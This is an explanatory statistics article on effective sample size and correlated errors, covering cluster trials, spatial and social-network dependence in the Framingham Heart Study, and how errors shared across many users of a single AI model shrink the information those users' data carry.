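# Effective sample size and correlated errors when many users query one AI model

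## Why correlated observations carry less information than their number suggests

Effective sample size, written n_eff, is the number of independent observations that would estimate an average as precisely as the correlated observations a researcher has. Epidemiologists and survey statisticians rely on it because their data usually come in groups, such as patients at one clinic or pupils in one classroom, and members of a group tend to resemble one another. A similar problem arises when many people use one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Suppose ten thousand people query a single model and 5 percent of them get a wrong answer. Ten thousand tosses of a coin would give a very precise estimate of its bias, but these ten thousand answers all came from the same model, so they may carry less information than ten thousand independent trials.

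The standard error of an average is the typical amount by which it would vary between repetitions of the study. For a proportion p among n independent observations, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n). With a proportion of 5 percent among 10,000 independent observations, the standard error is about 0.22 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from 4.6 to 5.4 percent.

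A 95 percent confidence interval is meant to contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies, a rate called its coverage. *On variation and uncertainty* (2016) points out that the interval achieves this coverage only if its assumptions are realistic. When data are correlated, a naive interval, which is computed as if all observations were independent, can have coverage far below 95 percent.

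### From covariance to the design effect

Write Y₁, …, Yₙ for the observations and Ȳ for their average. The variance of the average, which is the square of its standard error, has two parts:

Var(Ȳ) = (1/n²) × [ Σᵢ Var(Yᵢ) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ) ]

The first sum adds the variances of the individual observations. The second adds the covariances, which measure how much each pair of observations varies together. Lee and Ogburn (2019) explain in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* that a naive interval leaves out the second sum. The average need not be wrong, but it looks more precise than it is. With 10,000 observations there are 10,000 variances and almost 100 million covariances, so even a weak correlation can make the second sum the larger one.

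Health researchers mostly encounter correlation in clusters, which are groups of observations that share a source. Suppose that each patient's outcome is the sum of a part common to everyone in the clinic, with variance b, and a part specific to the patient, with variance w. Two patients in the same clinic then have covariance b, each has total variance σ² = b + w, and the correlation between them, called the intraclass correlation, is ρ = b/(b + w). It ranges from 0, when the clinic makes no difference, to 1, when all patients in a clinic have the same outcome.

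Now take k clusters of m observations each, so that n = km. Every observation has m − 1 companions in its own cluster, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ², and it has no correlation with anyone outside. The second sum is therefore n(m − 1)ρσ², which gives

Var(Ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor σ²/n is the variance that independent observations would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance of an average. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, credits it to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and applies it to tests of language models. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

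n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The effective sample size is n when ρ = 0. When ρ = 1, it falls to n/m, the number of clusters, because a second patient identical to the first adds no information.

A study of 2,000 patients in 40 clinics of 50, with ρ = 0.05, has a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 and an n_eff of about 580. If 5 percent of these patients have a complication, the naive 95 percent interval runs from 4.0 to 6.0 percent. The standard error should be larger by a factor of √3.45, or 1.86, so the corrected interval runs from 3.2 to 6.8 percent. Over repeated studies, the naive interval would contain the true value only about 71 percent of the time.

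A ρ of 0.05 is a plausible choice. Higgins, Eldridge and Li (2024), in *Including variants on randomized trials*, a chapter of the standard handbook for reviews of medical evidence, describe values below 0.05 as typical. They add that members of a family are usually more alike than residents of a town, who are usually more alike than residents of a region. The chapter's worked example is a school trial with 295 children in the treatment group, an average class size of about 30 and a ρ of 0.02. The design effect is 1.576, so the 295 children provide about as much information as 187 independent children, a reduction of more than a third.

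Researchers do not always correct for clustering, even when the clusters are obvious. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* (2016) reviewed 99 trials that assigned treatments to whole groups instead of individuals, and 14 of them reported no analysis that accounted for the grouping.

### More observations or more clusters

The design effect grows with m, so larger clusters bring diminishing returns. For a single cluster, n_eff is m/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which rises with m but never exceeds 1/ρ, or 20 when ρ = 0.05. For k clusters the ceiling is k/ρ, so adding clusters can in principle raise n_eff without limit. The table keeps ρ at 0.05 and varies the rest.

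| Clinics | Patients per clinic | Patients in all | Design effect | n_eff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 3.45 | 580 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 25.95 | 771 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 3.45 | 5,797 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500.95 | 20 |

Recruiting ten times as many patients raises n_eff by a third if they all come from the same 40 clinics, but tenfold if they are spread over ten times as many clinics.

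This ceiling can make a study impossible. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, describe planning a trial in the English West Midlands that aimed to raise breastfeeding rates from 40 to 50 percent. The region had 40 midwifery teams, 20 for each arm of the trial. With independent participants, the trial would have needed 385 women per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. Earlier trials suggested a ρ between 0.005 and 0.07. At 0.005 the ceiling is 20/0.005 = 4,000, and 22 women per team are enough. At 0.07 the ceiling is 286, below the required 385, so the trial could not have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change however many women each team recruited. The smallest increase it could then detect was about 12 percentage points, which would take 189 women per team.

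The limit also applies outside medicine. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied sources with correlated errors and found that the upper bounds on the sources' joint precision "tend to be remarkably low".

An analyst with data from many clusters does not have to guess ρ. The usual method is to compute a clustered standard error. For a plain average, the analyst takes each observation's deviation from the overall average, adds up the deviations within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, sums the squares and divides by n². The result estimates Var(Ȳ), and its square root is the clustered standard error. Squaring the totals includes the products of deviations from the same cluster, which account for the covariances that a naive calculation omits by squaring each deviation separately. The method is unreliable with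 few clusters. With only one, the estimated standard error is always zero because deviations from an average sum to zero.

### Three shapes of dependence

Correlation does not always come in separate clusters, and other patterns affect n_eff differently. Basak and Das (2018), in *Understanding Cross-sectional Dependence in Panel Data*, classify these patterns by λ, the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix (the n × n table of all variances and covariances). The variance of the average, Var(Ȳ), can never exceed λ/n. If λ stays bounded as n grows, dependence is weak and the average converges to the true mean at the usual rate. If λ grows in proportion to n, dependence is strong and λ/n stops falling.

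Observations that fall into many separate clusters of limited size are weakly dependent. Each new observation is correlated only with the few others in its cluster, so the design effect levels off at a constant and n_eff keeps growing with n.

Correlation that fades quickly with distance can be equally benign. Suppose the correlation between houses along a road is 0.5 for next-door neighbours, 0.25 for houses two doors apart, and halves with each further house. One house's correlations with all the others then add up to at most 2, the design effect approaches 3, and n_eff is about a third of n however long the road. The distance can also be social. Lee and Ogburn describe network dependence, where people closer together in a social network are more alike, either because they share traits or because they pass them on. If correlation falls only as one over the distance, however, the sum grows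 without limit, and the dependence is somewhere between weak and strong.

A common factor is a single influence on every observation, such as a miscalibrated laboratory machine that analyses every blood sample. It correlates every pair of observations, so the whole data set is one cluster and its effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Basak and Das prove that dependence is strong exactly when the data contain such factors. A fixed number of clusters can also produce strong dependence if the clusters keep growing.

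A common factor can bias some estimates without affecting others. If the machine adds the same error to each reading, the estimate of the average blood level is wrong, but the estimated difference between two treatment groups is unaffected. Andrews (2005), in *Cross-Section Regression with Common Shocks*, found a similar divide for economy-wide shocks. Under some conditions the ordinary test statistics remain valid, but when those conditions fail, the statistics grow without limit as the sample grows, even if the hypothesis being tested is true.

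Data from many clusters can help to tell these patterns apart. *Testing Cross-Sectional Dependence in Clustered Data* (Dev, Basak and Das, 2026) proposes a test that compares clusters of different sizes. The variance of a cluster's summed errors grows in proportion to the cluster's size under weak dependence, but with the square of the size under strong dependence. The test needs many independent clusters to detect this faster growth. When a factor is common to everyone, there is only one cluster. The factor shifts all the observations together, and in a single data set that shift is indistinguishable from a different true average.

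### What the claim is about

n_eff depends on the target of inference, which is the quantity and population a claim is about, as much as on the data. The ten thousand patients from one clinic in the last row of the table carry only as much information about clinics of that kind in general as 20 independent patients would, because whatever is peculiar to this clinic affects all of them. If the researcher instead wants to measure this clinic's own complication rate, its peculiarities are part of the target, and n_eff is the full ten thousand, provided nothing else makes the patients' outcomes correlated.

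Statisticians call a factor, such as the clinic, fixed if the claim concerns only the instances tested, and random if those instances stand for others that the researcher could have drawn. Gelman's *Analysis of variance* (2005) lists five definitions of these terms, some of them incompatible. Under the one closest to the wording here, a factor can change from fixed to random when the goal changes, even if the data and design stay the same. In Gelman's example, researchers believe that five medical treatments are the only ones in existence, then learn that the five belong to a larger family. In Gelman's framework, the estimates for the five stay the same, but the spread among them now also indicates how untested treatments may differ.

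The right standard error depends on the population the claim is about. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, built an artificial population of 10 million units in 100 clusters, with a treatment effect of +1 in half of the clusters and −1 in the other half. They assigned the treatment at random, drew 1 percent of the units at random, and repeated this 10,000 times. Ordinary standard errors came to 0.007 and gave intervals with 95 percent coverage. Clustered standard errors were seven times as large and gave 100 percent coverage, which is needlessly cautious because the samples already included every cluster the claim was about. If the 100 clusters had been drawn at random from 1,000, the clustered standard errors would have been right and the ordinary ones too small. Researchers can't calculate which case applies from the sample,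 because it contains no information about clusters that weren't drawn, so they have to know how the data were collected and what the claim covers.

Many researchers draw broader conclusions than their calculations support. Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists routinely treat the people in an experiment as random but seldom do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over those as well. This can dramatically increase false positives. An experimenter who shows 200 people the same photograph, for example, has sampled only one photograph.

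## The Framingham Heart Study and dependence between people who know each other

Health researchers often want to know whether two things are associated, such as smoking and lung cancer, as well as how common each one is. The effective sample size for an association depends on how each of the two variables is correlated between observations. Statisticians developed a correction for this correlation in mapped data in the 1980s.

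### Correlations between maps

Nearby regions tend to resemble one another in diet, industry and many other ways. Two maps that both vary smoothly can therefore look alike by chance. If both happen to have high values in the north, every northern region counts as evidence of a link, although together they are little more than one coincidence.

Richardson (1989), in *Processus spatialement dépendants*, presents a correction for this problem, joint work with Peter Clifford and Denis Hémon. Let r be the correlation coefficient between variables X and Y at N places. If X and Y are unrelated and the places are independent, r has a variance of 1/(N − 1). Spatial correlation in both variables usually raises that variance. The correction consists of estimating the variance and asking how many independent places would produce it:

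n_eff = 1 + 1/Var(r), where Var(r) ≈ Σₖ Nₖ C_X(k) C_Y(k) / (N² s_X² s_Y²)

The sum runs over classes of distance, such as all pairs of places between 50 and 100 kilometres apart. Nₖ is the number of ordered pairs in class k, C_X(k) and C_Y(k) are the estimated covariances of each variable at that distance, and s_X² and s_Y² are the variances. The pairs that match a place with itself form one separate class.

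The formula multiplies the covariances of the two variables, so n_eff for a correlation can be larger than n_eff for an average from the same places. In the earlier example of houses along a road, where correlation halves with each further house, n_eff for an average was about a third of n. If two unrelated variables both follow this pattern, the products of their correlations shrink by a factor of four per house and add up to two thirds, so n_eff for their correlation is 60 percent of n. If one of the variables has no spatial correlation, the products are zero and the ordinary test needs no correction.

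In simulations on square grids, a naive test that should falsely detect a link between unrelated variables in 5 percent of cases did so in 25 to 55 percent when both variables were strongly correlated in space. The corrected test's false detection rate was between 4.1 and 5.9 percent across all the grids and strengths of correlation.

One of Richardson's health examples compares lung cancer deaths among men in 82 French départements in 1968 and 1969 with three possible causes. Cigarette sales 15 years earlier had a correlation of 0.76 with lung cancer deaths, and the link remained significant (p = 0.001) even though n_eff was 15 instead of 82. The share of men working in the metal industry had a correlation of 0.63 and an n_eff of 16, and this link also remained significant. For the textile industry, the correlation was 0.28 and n_eff was 30. Its p-value rose from 0.01, which assumed the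 départements were independent, to above 0.1, so the link was no longer significant.

This correction is possible because a single map contains many pairs of places at each distance. If covariance depends only on distance, an analyst can average over those pairs as repeated measurements of the same quantity. Clifford, Richardson and Hémon had reservations about that assumption even for maps, and it is much harder to defend for people.

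### One town and its social ties

The Framingham Heart Study began in 1948 in Framingham, Massachusetts, to investigate the causes of heart disease. It has followed more than 15,000 people in five cohorts, examining them every two to eight years. According to Lee and Ogburn, participants make up close to a quarter of the town's population, and more than 1,500 extended families have several members in the study. Doctors use a formula derived from the study, the Framingham Risk Score, to estimate patients' ten-year risk of heart disease. More than 3,000 papers in leading medical journals use the study's data. Apart from some genetic studies that allow for family structure, these papers generally treat participants as independent.

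The study is also unusual because it has records of who knows whom. In the early 2000s, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler noticed that its tracking sheets named participants' social contacts, and used the sheets to reconstruct part of the town's social network. With this network, Lee and Ogburn could check whether socially connected participants had more similar health than others.

They give two reasons to expect network dependence. First, people with ties often share traits that researchers have not measured. People tend to befriend others like themselves (homophily), relatives share genes, and neighbours share an environment. Second, people transmit infections, habits and information directly to their contacts, who pass them on in turn. Both usually make the correlation between connected people positive. Distance in the network is the number of ties on the shortest path between two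 people, so a friend's friend is at distance two.

To detect such dependence, Lee and Ogburn adapted Moran's I, a statistic that geographers use for maps:

I = [ΣᵢΣⱼ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) / S₀] / [Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / n]

Here yᵢ is the value for person i, ȳ is the average, and S₀ is the sum of the weights wᵢⱼ. Lee and Ogburn set wᵢⱼ to 1 if persons i and j have a tie and 0 otherwise. The numerator is then the average product of deviations from ȳ over pairs of people with ties. It is positive if friends and relatives tend to fall on the same side of the average. Dividing by the variance puts it on a scale similar to a correlation's.

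A permutation test checks whether I is larger than expected by chance. The analyst keeps the network fixed, shuffles the values among its members, recomputes I, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an I at least as large as the original. Standardized I is the number of standard deviations by which the original exceeds the value expected by chance. The test relies on tied pairs being more alike than untied pairs, so it cannot detect dependence if everyone shares one source and every pair is equally close.

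### Narrow intervals and spurious associations

Lee and Ogburn simulated a network of 200 people who each started with an independent random value, which their neighbours then influenced over several rounds. The true average was always zero. They ran the simulation 500 times at each of four levels of influence, from none to strong, and computed a naive 95 percent interval each time. The coverage figures in the table come from Ogburn's lecture slides on the same simulations, *Social network dependence and the replication crisis*.

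| Dependence | Average estimated standard error | True standard deviation of the average | Coverage | Runs in which Moran's I was significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.071 | 0.076 | 93% | 5% |
| Weak | 0.059 | 0.083 | 84% | 38% |
| Medium | 0.051 | 0.086 | 76% | 76% |
| Strong | 0.046 | 0.090 | 70% | 89% |

The naive standard error is too small for two reasons. Influence makes the people in any one network more alike, which reduces the spread within the sample and therefore the naive standard error. It also makes the average vary more from run to run. In the last row, the true variance of the average is 3.8 times the estimated variance, so the 200 people provide about as much information as 52 independent people. The estimates are still correct on average, with a bias of at most 0.002.

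A second set of simulations examined the association between each person's predictor X and outcome Y, which spread independently through the same network. When the researchers shuffled Y, confidence intervals covered the true association of zero 94.8 percent of the time. Coverage fell to 88.6, 79.2 and finally 71.0 percent as dependence increased. The estimated standard error stayed at 0.031, while the true spread of the estimates rose from 0.031 to 0.074.

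Lee and Ogburn call the result a spurious association due to dependence. Suppose one circle of friends in a town happens to be heavier than average and, for unrelated reasons, has higher blood pressure. A naive analysis counts each member as separate evidence that weight and blood pressure are associated, although the circle is closer to a single observation.

Their extreme example involves no friendships. People are numbered from 1 to n, and a coin toss decides whether X rises or falls along the list. A second toss decides the same for Y. X and Y are independent, yet every data set shows a strong association, positive if the coins agree and negative if they don't. Collecting more people from the same list doesn't help, because there were only two coin tosses. When transmission was strong in the network simulations, the correlation coefficients similarly clustered near −1 and +1, and hardly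 any were near the true value of zero. Widening the interval around such an estimate is no longer an adequate remedy.

Confounding can also produce an association between variables that don't affect each other. A confounder is a common cause, such as age, which raises both blood pressure and the risk of dementia. It biases the estimate in the same direction in every town, so adding more towns makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. When a spurious association is due to dependence, its direction is random. It may be positive in one town and negative in the next, and it averages out to zero over many independent towns. Data from many separate clusters are therefore much safer, provided that the standard errors account for correlation within each cluster.

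The two problems can occur together. Lee and Ogburn generated an artificial variable on the real Framingham network and made it higher for people with many ties. It had no other connection to the participants' health or employment. The naive intervals for its association with four real outcomes, including blood pressure and having a job, covered zero in only 74 to 85 percent of runs. Adjusting for the number of ties centred the estimates on zero again, as expected for a confounder, but it may not have removed all the error in the intervals.

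### Reanalyses of Framingham papers

Lee and Ogburn then tested models from five published heart studies, the first five they found that they could replicate with public data. They used only the participants whose network information was readily available. They found strong evidence of dependence in two of the five and moderate evidence in some analyses of the other three.

One of the two was a 1991 paper by Lauer and colleagues on obesity and left ventricular mass, the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber. Among men, standardized I was 2.26 for heart mass and 1.64 for body mass index (BMI), with p-values of 0.01 and 0.05. Among women, it was 2.23 and 1.19, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.13. For the standard errors, however, the relevant dependence is in the residuals, the part of heart mass that the regression leaves unexplained. The evidence of residual dependence was clear for women (2.08,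 p = 0.03) but weak for men (1.12, p = 0.11). Lee and Ogburn count moderate values as a warning even when they aren't significant, since the test can easily miss dependence. But the result for men is also compatible with independent residuals.

The other paper, by Tsuji and colleagues in 1994, related eight measures of heart rate variability to deaths over four years. Survival time had a standardized I of 3.54. In the models that adjusted for age and sex, the standardized I of the residuals was between 1.75 and 2.05, and all the values were significant. In the models that also adjusted for clinical risk factors, it fell to about 1.5, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. Lee and Ogburn replicated 24 models in all, but these shared the same participants and deaths, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 24 separate studies would be.

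The largest values came from research on whether obesity is contagious. Christakis and Fowler reported in 2007 that people were more likely to become obese if their social contacts did. Lee and Ogburn fitted a simplified version of their model, using one examination and one sibling per participant. Standardized I was 7.10 for the participant's obesity, 15.91 for the sibling's earlier obesity (the predictor), and 2.76 for the residuals, all with p-values below 0.01. The 15.91 may partly result from the design, because participants paired with the same sibling share one value of the predictor. The residuals are stronger evidence of dependence because they still show it after the model accounts for the participant's earlier obesity and the sibling's obesity.

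These results are good evidence that some Framingham analyses relied on a false assumption of independence, but they don't show whether any of the medical conclusions are wrong. An association can be real even if its standard error is too small, and shared dependence can hide part of a true effect as easily as it can exaggerate one. Moran's I also doesn't provide an effective sample size, because with these weights it measures similarity only between people with direct ties, while a design effect depends on the correlations between all pairs.

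The claim about contagious obesity had drawn criticism on other grounds. Lyons argued that the original model was misspecified, and Shalizi and Thomas showed that observational data generally can't separate contagion from people's tendency to befriend others like themselves. Ogburn describes a later reanalysis that treats the town as one network instead of a collection of independent pairs. The estimated effect of giving each person one more obese contact was exactly zero, with a 95 percent interval from −1 to +1 percentage points in the probability of obesity. In a second analysis, raising the average BMI of a person's friends by half a standard deviation was estimated to raise that person's BMI by 0.25 points, with an interval from −0.47 to 0.98. The first result suggests that any contagion is small, but the second is compatible with an increase of almost one point. The method also assumes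 that researchers have observed every tie, but the Framingham records contain only some of them.

### Why networks are harder to correct than maps

Corrections for spatial correlation work partly because most places are far apart. On a square grid, a house has at most 24 others within three steps. If correlation halves with each step, a house's correlations with all the others add up to at most 8 however large the grid is, so the design effect never exceeds 9. Suppose instead that everyone in a social network has 15 contacts and that only one chain of contacts links any two people. Each person then has 15 others at distance one, 210 at distance two and 2,940 at distance three. Correlation still halves with each step, but the number of people grows fourteenfold, so the correlations within three steps add up to more than 400. Friends often have friends in common, so the number of people grows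 more slowly with distance in real networks, but Lee and Ogburn note that distances in social networks tend to stay short even as the sample grows.

Short distances also undermine the theory behind confidence intervals. The factor of 1.96 in a 95 percent interval comes from the normal distribution, and a central limit theorem justifies using that distribution for an average. Such theorems require dependence to be limited in some way. Mathematicians had proved the first ones for network dependence only in the two years before Lee and Ogburn wrote. Those theorems imposed strong restrictions, and it was unclear which real networks satisfied them. Researchers using the Framingham data don't know all the ties or the distance beyond which dependence is negligible. If they knew both, they could set the covariances beyond that distance to zero and estimate the variance fairly easily.

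The remaining option is to model the whole covariance matrix. Geneticists do this successfully when they study people who may be distantly related, because many genetic markers reflect the same family tree, whereas network researchers usually have only a few variables measured at one point in time. In Lee and Ogburn's simulations, a similar model largely restored coverage when given the true covariance matrix, but even slight errors in the matrix made coverage fall again. They also applied the method to the paper on heart mass, using the recorded ties in place of the unknown matrix, and still found strong evidence of dependence.

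The recorded ties are a poor substitute because people can also be correlated through indirect connections. *Disentangling network dependence among multiple variables* (Dong, Zigler and Lee, 2025) derives the covariance matrix after a single round of influence. If A is the table of ties, with a 1 for each pair of contacts, the matrix contains both A and A². A² counts the mutual friends of each pair, and two people who have never met become correlated when the same friend influences both. With enough mutual friends, they can be more strongly correlated than two people who know each other. Each further round adds correlation along longer paths, and a snapshot of the network doesn't show how many rounds there have been.

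Dong and colleagues compared two corrections for dependence in simulated networks of 500 people. One assumes that a trait has spread for a single round, and the other that it has spread for so long that the dependence has reached equilibrium. Each uses its assumed covariance matrix to transform the variables into uncorrelated ones before an ordinary regression. The table shows how often the regression then found an association between unrelated variables when dependence was strong, compared with a target of 5 percent.

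| How the trait really spread | No correction | Correction assuming one round | Correction assuming equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 19.2% | 3.0% | 18.8% |
| To equilibrium | 87.8% | 68.4% | 4.4% |

Each correction works only when its assumption is right; otherwise, false positives remain several times too frequent. Researchers with only one snapshot have to use prior knowledge to choose between the two corrections.

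### When the dependence does no harm

*Nonsense associations in Markov random fields with pairwise dependence* (Bhattacharya, Mukherjee and Ogburn, 2024) narrows the earlier warning by Lee and Ogburn by showing mathematically when tests that ignore dependence fail. It proves that, for normally distributed data and under some further conditions, ordinary regression has the intended false positive rate if the predictor is independent from person to person, however dependent the outcome is. The test fails only when the predictor and the regression errors have similar patterns of dependence. This contradicts the usual textbook advice that correlated errors always require a correction, although modelling the correlation can still give more precise estimates.

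Richardson's formula shows why: it multiplies the covariances of the two variables, so the product is zero if either covariance is zero. The same principle applies to randomized experiments. If researchers assign a treatment to each person by coin toss, the treatment has no network dependence, and tests based on the random assignment are valid regardless of any dependence in the outcome.

The theorem gives no reason to trust the obesity study's results, because the predictor there had the strongest dependence of all. It is more relevant to the study of heart rate variability. None of that study's eight predictors had significant dependence, and five had a standardized I below 1, so the dependence in the residuals may be less of a problem than it appears. However, the theorem covers ordinary regression, not the survival models used in that paper, and dependence in the other three predictors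 was close to significant, with p-values between 0.06 and 0.08.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also considered the case in which every pair of people has the same correlation, ρ. The n_eff of an average then can't exceed 1/ρ, but the test of a correlation coefficient is unaffected, because subtracting the average removes any shift that everyone shares equally. If a single influence dominates both variables and raises some people's values while lowering others', subtracting the average doesn't remove it, and the correlation coefficient moves towards −1 or +1 even though the variables are unrelated.

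### Testing obesity and heart mass again

A newer approach does not require specifying the full covariance matrix. *Network-Constrained Matching and Randomization-Based Inference for Causal Effects* (Dong and Lee, 2026) re-examines whether obesity increases left ventricular mass, using 2,347 Framingham participants with 3,817 recorded ties. Of these participants, 371 were obese at the first of two examinations.

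The method begins by matching obese participants with others of similar age, sex, blood pressure, smoking, alcohol use and initial heart mass. Ordinary matching tends to put friends and relatives together because they are similar, so Dong and Lee allowed no two people within three ties of each other into the same set. They then compared heart mass at the second examination within each set and combined the results. Results from different sets can still be correlated, since siblings, for example, may be in different sets. Dong and Lee calculate the largest values these covariances could have, rather than estimating them.

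In their simulations of 300 people with strong dependence, both steps were necessary. A plain regression found a nonexistent effect in 24.2 percent of runs. Matching people who were far apart, without allowing for covariance between the sets, lowered the rate only to 19.6 percent. When the researchers also used the true dependence structure, which they knew because they had created it, the rate fell to 5.8 percent.

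In the Framingham data, matching on health and habits alone gave a p-value of about 0.00000001. With the new matching, the p-value could be as high as 0.625 if the covariances between the results of different sets were as large as possible, which is very unlikely. If the covariances are less than 5 percent of their maximum, the effect is still significant, however slowly dependence fades with distance. Above 5 percent, whether it is significant depends on how quickly dependence fades.

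The simulations give a rough idea of how large the allowance should be. Under strong dependence, allowances of 2 percent of the maximum or less did not keep false positives at 5 percent, but larger ones generally did. If dependence in Framingham is no stronger than in those simulations, the link between obesity and heart mass probably holds. But the simulations can't determine the right allowance for Framingham, because the simulated network was much smaller and had a different structure, and the Framingham data come from only one partly observed network.

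## Many users asking one model

Two people who query the same AI model need not know each other, yet the wrong answers they get can have the same cause, such as a gap in the model's training data. In Framingham, researchers lacked a full list of the ties that could make participants' outcomes dependent on one another. Here all the ties are known, because each user has just one, to the model, but the difficulty is that every user relies on that same source.

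### Variation between users and between models

A model's error rate, θ, is the share of all its users' questions that it answers wrongly. Suppose the model is one draw from a population of models that developers could have released instead, whose error rates have mean p and variance Var(θ). The variable Yᵢ is 1 if user i gets a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.

For a given θ, the errors of independently sampled users are independent. If 5 percent of a model's answers are wrong, the next randomly chosen user has a 5 percent chance of getting a wrong answer, whether or not the previous user got one. Souza-Rodrigues (2016) relies on this conditional independence for economic data in *Nonparametric Regression with Common Shocks*. He credits Andrews with showing that random sampling guarantees it even when a common shock affects everyone.

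The variance of the observed error rate Ȳ then has two parts:

Var(Ȳ) = Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/n

Var(θ) is the variance between models. The other term is the variance from sampling only n users of a given model, averaged over models. Adding users shrinks the sampling term but does not change Var(θ).

The correlation between users follows from the same setup. Two users of a model with error rate θ both get wrong answers with probability θ². The average of θ² over all models exceeds p² by exactly Var(θ), which is therefore the covariance of the two errors. Each error has a total variance of p(1 − p), so

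ρ = Var(θ) / [p(1 − p)]

In the example of ten thousand users from the beginning, p is 5 percent. If error rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between models, then ρ = 0.0004/0.0475, or about 0.0084. Learning that one user got a wrong answer raises the probability of a wrong answer for another user only from 5 to 5.8 percent. But with all 10,000 users in a single cluster, even this small correlation gives a design effect of about 85 and an n_eff of about 117.

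| Users | Standard error for this model (points) | Standard error for models of this kind (points) | n_eff for models of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.18 | 2.95 | 55 |
| 1,000 | 0.69 | 2.11 | 106 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.01 | 117 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 2.00 | 119 |

Data from users beyond the first thousand add almost no information about models of this kind. Multiplying the larger standard errors by the usual 1.96 may not give a valid 95% interval either, because only one model was drawn from the population, and a valid interval then depends on how error rates are distributed across models.

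The standard deviation of 2 points is an assumption, and n_eff depends heavily on it. For 10,000 users, n_eff would be about 450 with a standard deviation of 1 point and about 30 with 4 points. The users' data can't be used to estimate the standard deviation, because 10,000 users of a model with a 5 percent error rate would produce the same kind of data whether every model had that rate or rates ranged from 1 to 10 percent. Economists face a similar limit when they observe many households in only one state of the economy. *Estimation with Aggregate Shocks* (2020) shows that inference from such cross-sectional data alone generally fails when people make decisions under uncertainty about the economy as a whole.

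### Why tests for network dependence miss a shared model

Corrections for dependence in social networks work only if the dependence weakens with distance, but any two users of a shared model have the same covariance, Var(θ), however far apart they are.

Moran's I, the statistic that revealed dependence in Framingham, cannot detect this pattern at all. If every pair is equally close, all the weights wᵢⱼ are 1 for i ≠ j, and they add up to S₀ = n(n − 1). Deviations from an average sum to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. That square consists of the n squared deviations plus the products for all pairs, which means that the products must add up to minus the squared deviations:

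Σᵢ≠ⱼ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yⱼ − ȳ) = −Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Inserting this into the formula for Moran's I gives

I = [−Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / n(n − 1)] / [Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)² / n] = −1/(n − 1)

The result is the same for any data whose values are not all equal. With 10,000 users, I is −0.0001 whether the model is excellent or terrible. Shuffling the values doesn't change I, so the permutation test always gives a p-value of 1.

An error rate that is higher for everyone raises ȳ and drops out of the deviations, so using the users' real friendships as weights wouldn't help. The test can only detect uneven errors among the model's users. For example, if the model is bad at tax questions and the analyst gives weight to pairs who asked about the same subject, Moran's I will be positive.

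### The case for each view of the sampling unit

Analysts disagree about whether the standard error should include between-model variance. Those who leave it out argue that the model is the thing being measured. A hospital that has bought one model wants to know how often that model is wrong, and the errors its users share count toward that rate. Suppose the contract allows an error rate of 6 percent and the observed rate is 5 percent. With a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, the model is comfortably within the limit. With a standard error of 2.0 points, the hospital couldn't tell whether the model meets the limit. In their view it already has enough evidence to decide, because the added uncertainty is about models it doesn't use.

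Statistical theory supports this position. Andrews proved that when a common shock affects a whole sample, regression estimates converge, as the sample grows, to their values given the shock that occurred. Here, those are the values for this model. Working in linguistics, Milička (2024) similarly concludes in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that different characters simulated on one model are not independent, but that a researcher can safely generalise from them to that model under the same settings and similar ways of choosing prompts.

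The opposing argument starts from the fact that researchers usually make claims about language models in general, or about minds. Few psychologists who give a personality test to a language model care about that particular version, which the developer may withdraw before the paper appears. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, gives the example of a study that collects 1,000 completions from one model and analyses them as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the intervals artificially narrow. Because completions cost very little, a researcher could also make almost any difference statistically significant by generating more.

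Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, uses the term pseudoreplication for the error of counting repeated observations of one unit as separate units. A person who reads 40 sentences in an experiment provides 40 observations but is still one participant, and Lin treats a model that answers 40 prompts in one session the same way. When a study compares several models, each model counts as one unit.

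Lin accepts that separate completions in fresh conversations may be independent draws from one model's distribution of outputs, and objects only to treating them like answers from different people. The unit of analysis also depends on the study design. It is the prompt condition in a study of prompt wording within one model, and the session in a test of repeatability. Lin would let a researcher average 20 sessions to estimate the score of one named model. The two positions still differ on how far a conclusion may extend beyond that model.

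### From this version to other models and to people

For a claim about this version, the standard error of 0.22 points is right and n_eff is 10,000 if the answers are independent. This requires that the users are a random sample of those the claim covers, that the version doesn't change during the study, and that each answer is freshly generated. Lin warns that some research software stores a model's reply and returns it whenever the same query recurs, in which case a thousand copies of that reply count as one observation.

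Next month's update is a new model that has much in common with the present one, so the relevant variance is that of the change between versions. If updates typically move the error rate up or down by 1 point, a prediction of next month's rate from today's data has a standard error of about 1.02 points, the same as an estimate from roughly 450 independent observations. Treating the model as fixed would give a standard error of 0.22 points, which is far too small. Using the whole between-model variance would ignore how similar successive versions are.

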